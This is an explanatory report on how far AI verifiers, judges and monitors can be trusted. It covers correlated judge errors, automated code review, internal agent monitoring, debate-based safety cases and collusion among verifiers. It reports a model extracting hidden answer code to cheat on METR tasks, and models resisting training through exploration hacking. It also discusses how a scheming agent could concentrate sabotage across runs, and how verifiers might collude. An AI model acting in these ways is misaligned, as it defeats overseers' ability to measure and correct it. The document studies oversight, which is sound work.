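In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and more than 99.99% with 101.

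The theorem also implies that larger juries are less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a jury of nine 27%. The same applies to the 40 errors that the verifiers in the count tend to miss. Each verifier catches 10% of them, but a majority of three would catch about 3%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because AI verifiers often make the same mistakes even when they never see each other's verdicts. If their mistakes were always the same, a hundred verifiers would be no more accurate than one.

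### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey research shows how much a correlated pool is worth. Leslie Kish gave it in 1965 for surveys in which some of the people questioned resemble each other, so that each extra answer adds less information. For k verifiers whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, whereas averaging k correlated votes divides it by the smaller number n_eff. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are therefore worth

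9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

Adding more judges with the same correlation raises n_eff toward 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, but never above it.

| Verifiers in the pool | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.391 | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 |

Three verifiers at the lower correlation are worth about as much as nine at the higher one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports the same diminishing returns in ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell as a jury grew from one judge to five, and adding the second judge reduced it most.

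The effective number of votes doesn't measure accuracy, and because it is an average, it can hide a small group of faults that every verifier misses. On the 100 faulty pieces in the count, the two verifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.63, which makes the pair worth 1.23 votes. That average hides the difference between 60 of the pieces, where the verifiers complement each other well, and the other 40, where they hardly do.

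### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task called natural language inference. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as ground truth.

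The judges were individually right on 64–72% of 1,000 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. On 29 of those pairs, they all gave the same wrong answer. As a result, a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 99.98% expected under independence.

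The pattern was similar on two more inference tasks and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

| Task | Best judge | Panel | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
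| Picking the better response (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Rewording the prompt or changing the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some judges made the panel less accurate. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, the majority vote was 1.3 points more accurate.

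People seem to err more independently than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three inference tasks. The estimate assumes that raters are interchangeable. It also overstates their independence because people supplied the answer key, so a misreading that most people share is counted as the right answer instead of a shared error.

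*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) also compared how well models and people spot faulty items in two sets of paired test sentences. A panel of three models did worse than one person on the first set. On the second, it did about as well as one person but worse than three. Other people's judgements were again the standard, so this comparison has the same bias.

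Natural language inference is also an unusual kind of checking. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, where a judge's "error" may be a defensible reading that other judges share. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. But all four tasks have only two or three possible answers, and Kohli did not test work such as searching a long program for faults, where different verifiers might notice different ones.

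### Small judges, repeated verdicts and a different design

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters could judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were right. It then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge, Phi-4, 89.55%, so tripling the computation improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The judges could see the reference answers, which makes the task easier than most delegated verification.

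A developer can also ask one judge the same question several times. This averages out errors that vary between attempts, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the share of each kind of error on LLMBar, a set of paired responses designed to be misleading. The correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. By Kish's formula, five verdicts from one of these judges are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent verdicts.

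The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It did no better than chance, so it is a poor test of voting. Stronger evidence comes from predictions of the juries' accuracy on LLMBar, which were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 when they included the measured correlation. Juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

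Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge with a different design is more likely to make different mistakes. They compared two decision models with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. Decision models are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

In the 84 cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong verdict, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The typical jury of decision models and language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

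Some of these shared errors may be cases where the human label is itself disputable. Several people had rated the work in 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those 72. A developer who relies on the human label would still find that a second opinion from a differently built model rarely helped her catch these errors.

### Where panels have helped

Earlier work was more favourable to panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli reads this result as a comparison with the average judge, which is easier for a panel to beat than the best judge. Kohli's own panel also beat its average member on the first task, scoring 72.0%, which was 4.5 points higher. A panel therefore protects a developer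 who doesn't know which judge is best and might otherwise pick a poor one.

A panel can also beat its best member even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But in Kohli's panel, judges from the same family were barely more alike than the rest, so a developer can't assume that mixing families will help on her task.

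Choosing judges with opposite biases is another way to get more from a panel. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which of two responses was safer. Superficial features swayed the verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, almost always preferred a harmful response that opened with an apology to the same response without one. They then built a jury of three that included one judge biased towards the first response and another biased towards the second. This jury was less swayed by these features than juries of all the large models or all the small ones. It still favoured apologies, because most of the models shared that bias and voting can't cancel a shared bias.

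The largest gains came from choosing a new jury for each case. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with ten judges and human scores for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, they trained a small model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a person's, using features of the text such as length and complexity. For each case, the system picked the judges predicted to be most reliable and gave more weight to those with the highest predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did badly on long answers, so the system rarely chose it for those.

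Li and colleagues measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the system ranks the work in the same order as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. These are the results for whether answers stuck to their sources:

| Method | Agreement with people (tau) |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
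| Jury chosen for each case | 0.68 |

The jury chosen for each case also had the highest average agreement on the other five combinations of task and criterion. The method makes better use of existing human judgements, but it needs human scores for training, so it offers little help on work that people can't judge. Its training also carried over only partly to new subject areas.

### Ways to combine the verdicts

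The rule for combining verdicts determines which kind of error a pool reduces. Suppose the developer in the count uses three verifiers that each reject 5% of sound work at random. The table compares three verifiers that share the weakness with three that each independently catch 90% of every kind of fault. In the last row, a person who is always right decides whenever the verifiers disagree.

| Rule | Faulty pieces accepted, shared weakness | Faulty pieces accepted, independent errors | Sound pieces rejected |
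|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 42 | 10 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 41 | 3 | 7 |
| Reject if any of three objects | 29 | 0 | 128 |
| A person decides if the three disagree | 29 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false rejections here because the verifiers make those errors independently. It barely reduces false acceptances, because most of the faults that get through are ones each verifier usually misses. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would see it rise from 91.3% to 95.2%, although almost as much faulty work passed as before.

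*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a panel of 14 AI validators and found that a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid outputs. It also tested rules that let a minority of validators veto an output. The best of these, which required four objections, still rejected only 30.9% of invalid outputs, while accepting 95.5% of valid ones.

The strictest rule rejects work if any verifier objects. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies it to database code, on the grounds that safety-first users would rather reject good code than accept bad code. In the count, moving from one verifier to three under this rule stops 13 more faulty pieces and rejects 83 more sound ones. With nine verifiers, the developer would throw out 333 of the 900 sound pieces and still accept about 15 faulty ones. The developer would throw out fewer sound pieces if the verifiers tended to reject the same ones.

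Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy helps when some judges are clearly better than others, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where fixed weights beat both a plain average and the best judge. In Kohli's panel the judges were closer in accuracy, and weighting raised the score on the first task from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

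Passing disagreements to a person makes better use of a pool, because the majority is more often wrong when verifiers disagree. On Kohli's first task, the majority was right on 63.1% of the 681 pairs where the judges disagreed, compared with 90.9% of the 319 unanimous ones. If a person had settled all the disagreements correctly, accuracy would have risen from 72.0% to 97.1%, but she would have had to read about two-thirds of the pairs, a share inflated by the many contested pairs in the sample. In the count, she would read 155 of the 1,000 pieces and would not see the 29 faulty ones that all three verifiers accept.

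In a cheaper variant, Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to a language model. This more than halved the cost on most of their datasets. With an inexpensive second model, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight. The second model could correct errors in the cases it received, but not the first model's confident errors, most of which it would have repeated anyway.

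### Why measuring independence takes ground truth

A developer can measure how often her verifiers agree without knowing any right answers, but the agreement rate doesn't show how independent their errors are. Two verifiers that agree on 90% of cases might each be right about 95% of the time with unrelated errors, or 90% of the time with half their errors shared. She needs labelled cases to distinguish these two possibilities.

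Some statistical methods estimate each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, without labels. The best known, the Dawid-Skene method, assumes that judges' votes are independent given the right answer, so it can count a shared error as evidence of accuracy. On Kohli's first task, it scored 70.7%, while a simple majority vote scored 72.0%.

Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, even when they were unanimous. In samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every vote separately found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

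Measuring the correlation takes more labels when errors are rare. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 labelled pairs, but the judges in that study were wrong about a third of the time. In the count, a random 200 pieces would include about 20 faulty ones, and the verifier would miss about eight of them, which is too few to show how often a second verifier would miss the same ones.

AI verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels a developer needs, but not by much when the verifier is weak. To estimate how much of a generator's work is faulty, she can have the verifier check all of it, have experts label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the verifier's average error. If the verdicts cost nothing, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the verifier's MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. The verifier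 in the baseline count has an MCC of 0.75, so it would reduce the number of labels by 56%. With shared errors, its MCC drops to 0.52 and the reduction to 27%.

According to Kohli's summary, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the required ground truth by more than half. The limit doesn't apply to the 56% saving, because the baseline verifier judges 94.5% of the work correctly while the generator gets 90% right. But if a model is more capable than any available judge, a team that would need 1,000 expert labels to evaluate it without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

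## AI verifiers at work in software and research

Companies already let AI check much of their work, although nobody has settled how far AI verifiers make the same errors as the systems they check. Delegation has gone furthest in software, and AI developers are now extending it to research. Much of the evidence on the results comes from the developers themselves.

### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but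 took no part in the analysis.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

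People reviewed a smaller share of the changes, but the number they reviewed rose. If the share was also 89% in early 2025, then people reviewed 89 of every 100 changes at that time and skipped 11. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 211 of these, more than twice as many as before, and skipped about 99, nine times as many.

Most of the extra human review was shallow. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviews with comments didn't get faster. In 2026 the slowest tenth of changes with such reviews took at least 73 hours from start to finish, compared with 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review, and it later began to approve some changes automatically.

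The data come from a single company with no limits on its AI spending, and the engineers chose when to start using AI. With stricter controls, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase in output to AI, rather than a doubling. They counted directly who reviewed the code, so the shift in reviewers doesn't depend on that estimate.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one broke something. If AI reviewers were letting many more faults through, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all changes fell slightly. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it doesn't rule out other downsides.

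The revert rate counts only the faults that somebody notices, and people notice fewer faults when they read less of the code. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them, or 25. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 100 and developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate stays the same, but the number of unnoticed faults rises from 25 to 75. Some faults, such as a security hole or code that is hard to maintain, may also take longer to surface than the study lasted.

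Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues estimate that AI use led to 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The extra fixes may have addressed old bugs or new ones that AI introduced, and the data can't distinguish the two. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers could not see whether the fixes touched the same files as the AI-written changes.

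The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it measures how often reviewers accept work, and the reviewers had changed. A more lenient reviewer can keep the merge rate steady while the code gets worse.

### Helping reviewers or replacing them

In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), most developers say they use AI to help with code review but leave the verdict to a person. For example, 79% use AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% check whether the comments that AI posts are valid. Between 39% and 46% use AI to write review comments with a person involved, while 13–23% let it write them on its own.

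Records from open-source projects suggest that replacement is common too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which AI agents did a substantial part of the review of AI-generated changes, and people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI but less than 30% of changes by people who run fleets of agents.

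Records can't always show whether AI is helping reviewers or replacing them. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of all changes without commenting. Such an approval counts as human review whether the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong or just glanced at the AI's review and clicked "approve".

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has published one of the more detailed accounts of an AI reviewer in everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer trained as part of OpenAI's Codex coding models. It can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. This lets it check how a change affects other parts of the program. In OpenAI's tests, giving GPT-5 the same access led it to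 catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms.

The reviewer deliberately leaves out some of the faults it suspects, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. OpenAI wants each comment to be worth more than it costs, as measured by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct warning saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through disruption. A warning that is 80% likely to be correct saves an average of 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. One that is 30% likely to be correct wastes an average of 6 minutes (18 − 10 − 14 = −6), so the reviewer should leave it out, even though three in ten such warnings would point to a real fault.

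Withholding some correct warnings to avoid false alarms makes sense for a tool that helps human reviewers, who can still find the fault themselves. But if a company treats the absence of comments as approval, it accepts a fault each time the AI reviewer withholds a correct warning. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and describe the AI reviewer as a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgement. They recommend a separate verifier for training, where false alarms matter less and the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible.

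By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures are evidence that many of the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses, because they cover only the comments it made.

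OpenAI tested how often an AI reviewer misses faults, using faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of them, even when it used a small fraction of the generator's computation. But the test leaves out any fault that the earlier reviewer missed, so it can't reveal blind spots that the two reviewers share.

The same model writes the code and reviews it, so shared blind spots are a particular concern. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known faults in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its accuracy fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the faults in Codex's code may also have been harder to find. In everyday use, authors acted on 46% of the comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human changes. Trębacz and colleagues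 conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. All of these results come from OpenAI, which also reports fewer bug fixes after merging but gives no figure.

### Research that a benchmark can score

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. Claude worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

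A method first had to improve the model's score on a safety benchmark without making the model less capable. An agent that tries many methods against one benchmark may find one that works only on that benchmark, so Anthropic also tested the best methods on benchmarks it had withheld. It then tested the methods with Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations, and on a model more than four times as large. Finally, it compared Claude's methods with ideas from experienced researchers.

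Anthropic's main measure is the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closes. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. For a model that starts at 60% on an honesty benchmark, closing 85% of the gap would raise the score to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%. Claude reached its result through repeated testing, so the difference may partly reflect the number of attempts rather than the quality of the ideas.

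The withheld tests make it less likely that Claude merely exploited one benchmark. But they check only behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a model can score well on every deception test and still deceive people in a situation they don't cover. Anthropic ran the study on its own system and reported the results.

### One model, three scores

A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

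| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three are based on the same answers from the same model. An automatic check that accepted every passing answer would have produced the highest estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and its tasks are too short to reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours.

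Even the lowest estimate could be too low or too high. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is if it could have solved the task honestly. But if METR missed some of the cheating, it counted those attempts as successes, and the estimate is too high.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR is separate from OpenAI, but OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

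### Research that only experts can judge

Most research has no benchmark to show whether it succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce a paper. The original authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for a conference.

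The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their ideas on small datasets, abandoned the promising ones too early and drew conclusions their evidence didn't support. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

The agents also had AI reviewers. One, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion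 too much weight.

The stricter AI reviewer's results don't show that it can tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To test whether the AI reviewer can do this, researchers would have to include some good papers.

The human verdicts may also be biased, since the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Ordinary peer review is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the experts in this study knew the questions far better than most reviewers would, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others can check them.

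### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses AI to measure how much of its own research AI does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). Claude "leads" a task when the rating reaches level 4, which means Claude does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

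Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the 26% figure depends on how well they distinguish level 3 from level 4. Over 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, so at least 64% was rated level 3. If the raters misrated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be errors. A steady bias like this would matter less for the rise since February, as long as the raters and the records stayed comparable. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

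Anthropic also checks its agents' conduct mostly with AI. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, so people see roughly one transcript per one to two million through this route.

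According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, these figures come from Anthropic, which plans to bring in outside evaluators. The figures show how much the monitors process, but not how much misconduct they miss. The 50 transcripts are the ones the system ranks as most urgent, so people who read them can find false alarms but not false acceptances. To estimate what the monitors miss, people would also have to read a random sample of transcripts the system never flagged.

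## What would justify relying on AI verifiers

Developers that already let AI check most of their work could also let it take over AI safety research, and some may do so without deciding to. If agents completed 10,000 research tasks a day that would each take a person four hours, the person approving the results could not tell whether the agents had made up their safety findings.

### Three ways to hand over, and two conditions

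A developer could hand over safety work to AI in three ways. It could trust one AI system with all the remaining work, up to making superintelligence safe. It could give the system a smaller job, such as building a more capable successor that then takes over. Or it could ask an AI adviser whether to hand over the work, and follow the advice.

Advocates of handing this work over to AI agents argue that doing so could be safer than continued human oversight if the agents meet two conditions. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear and will stay that way until the job is done. Advocates don't claim that handing over would be safe in absolute terms.

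Capability looks like the easier condition to test. A developer can have agents work alongside its staff for months and see whose suggestions turn out better. It can also leave 2024's safety research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. But these tests only cover work that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success, and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. A developer can't use such a question as a test without already knowing the answer. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents could do the engineering but failed at research judgement, so they would not have met the capability condition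 even for ordinary research.

Advocates suggest several arguments for trusting AI agents, which a developer could combine. The developer could try to show that the agents have acceptable goals, that they watch each other closely enough to notice if a few misbehave, or that they gain more from behaving well than from misbehaving. It could also have agents do years' worth of research under human supervision and show that further research would be unlikely to change the decision.

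All of these arguments are weaker if the agents fail together. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken philosophical argument spreads through thousands of copies of one model and changes how they behave. A human overseer might have noticed and objected, but another copy probably wouldn't. Replacing people with agents therefore avoids adding this risk only if the agents' failures are no more correlated with each other than with the failures of the people they replace. This is a demanding requirement because frontier models' errors are often strongly correlated, although that correlation has been measured for mistakes, not goals.

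Bowkis and colleagues argue that a handover could go wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice, and some of those errors won't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. People make serious research errors too, but most fields correct them through later experiments. In alignment, a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone corrects the mistake.

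### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to show to rely on a system trained through debate. Their example is a slightly superhuman research agent at an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

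The argument needs a debate protocol that rewards correct answers. This premise has gained the most support, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their proofs about prover-estimator debate the following month. The proofs show that the protocol can approximate a much longer process in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. They can't show that the longer process finds the truth. A word could change meaning between subclaims, so that each subclaim passes but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. The judges must also be free of serious systematic error, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts to establish.

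Debaters could pursue other aims even when the verdict is correct, so Holland and colleagues argue that overseers should evaluate everything a debate conveys to the judge. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they acknowledge that true but subtly misleading claims might get past the final check on a paper.

Training must also converge on good play. Algorithms can quickly find the equilibrium of games small enough to write out as a table, but debates between language models are far more complex. The best evidence so far comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose generator stayed near its peak accuracy when it trained with a critic. They caution that a stable win rate doesn't show that training has settled, because both players could still be changing at the same pace. Late in training, their critic also rarely conceded that a solution was correct,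 so training did not produce two honest players.

Convergence means little if the model never tried some of the strategies that would have earned more. Training can only reinforce what a model does, so a model could keep its current behaviour by avoiding certain answers. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sufficiently capable models may resist training in this way, so developers can't assume that a model has explored enough.

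Finally, errors have to be rare enough for the intended use. To keep the error rate from drifting after deployment, the developer would keep running debates on every answer and action and regularly retrain the model on the results. Buhl and colleagues then assume the worst about the remaining errors and ask how many the agent would need in order to sabotage the research.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of its actions are bad, an average of one per run. If sabotage takes five bad actions and they occur independently, about 0.4% of runs would contain enough. If it takes only one, 63% would. But a scheming agent could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. If it behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took five bad actions in the other, it would sabotage 20% of runs at the same average error rate. The argument therefore also depends on the resets, which are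 meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Of the premises above, only the one about the protocol is supported by mathematical proofs, and those proofs hold only under certain conditions. Some experimental evidence exists on training, but nobody can guarantee exploration, and the acceptable error rate depends on the use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and notes that none of it had been through formal peer review.

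### Faults that a verifier sees but doesn't report

A verifier that raises no objection may have found no fault, or it may have found one and not reported it. The reason can be harmless. OpenAI's code reviewer leaves out doubtful warnings by design, and Saunders and colleagues' models seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't mention. A more serious possibility is collusion, in which a verifier lets a fault pass because it and the generator both benefit.

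In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can readily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions. The excerpt in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* explains that collusion becomes harder as the systems' knowledge, abilities, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. A developer could use competitors, specialists and auditors whose job is to expose one another. A conspiracy fails if even one member reports it. If ten verifiers all see a fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 89%, compared with 20% if they are copies that always decide alike.

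Critics reply that twenty systems far more intelligent than people will probably find a way to cooperate if they would all do better by it. They needn't share goals or even communicate, as long as each can predict what the others will do. Two systems with different aims might both prefer dividing the gains to being shut down. On this view, setting them against each other works only while they are too weak to see that they could cooperate instead.

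Defenders answer that the worry about collusion treats every capable system as an agent with long-term plans. A system that only searches code for faults may have nothing to gain from colluding. They also think critics need something close to a proof before dismissing such a promising approach. Some people who find Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups of AI systems still expect two very capable debaters to collude.

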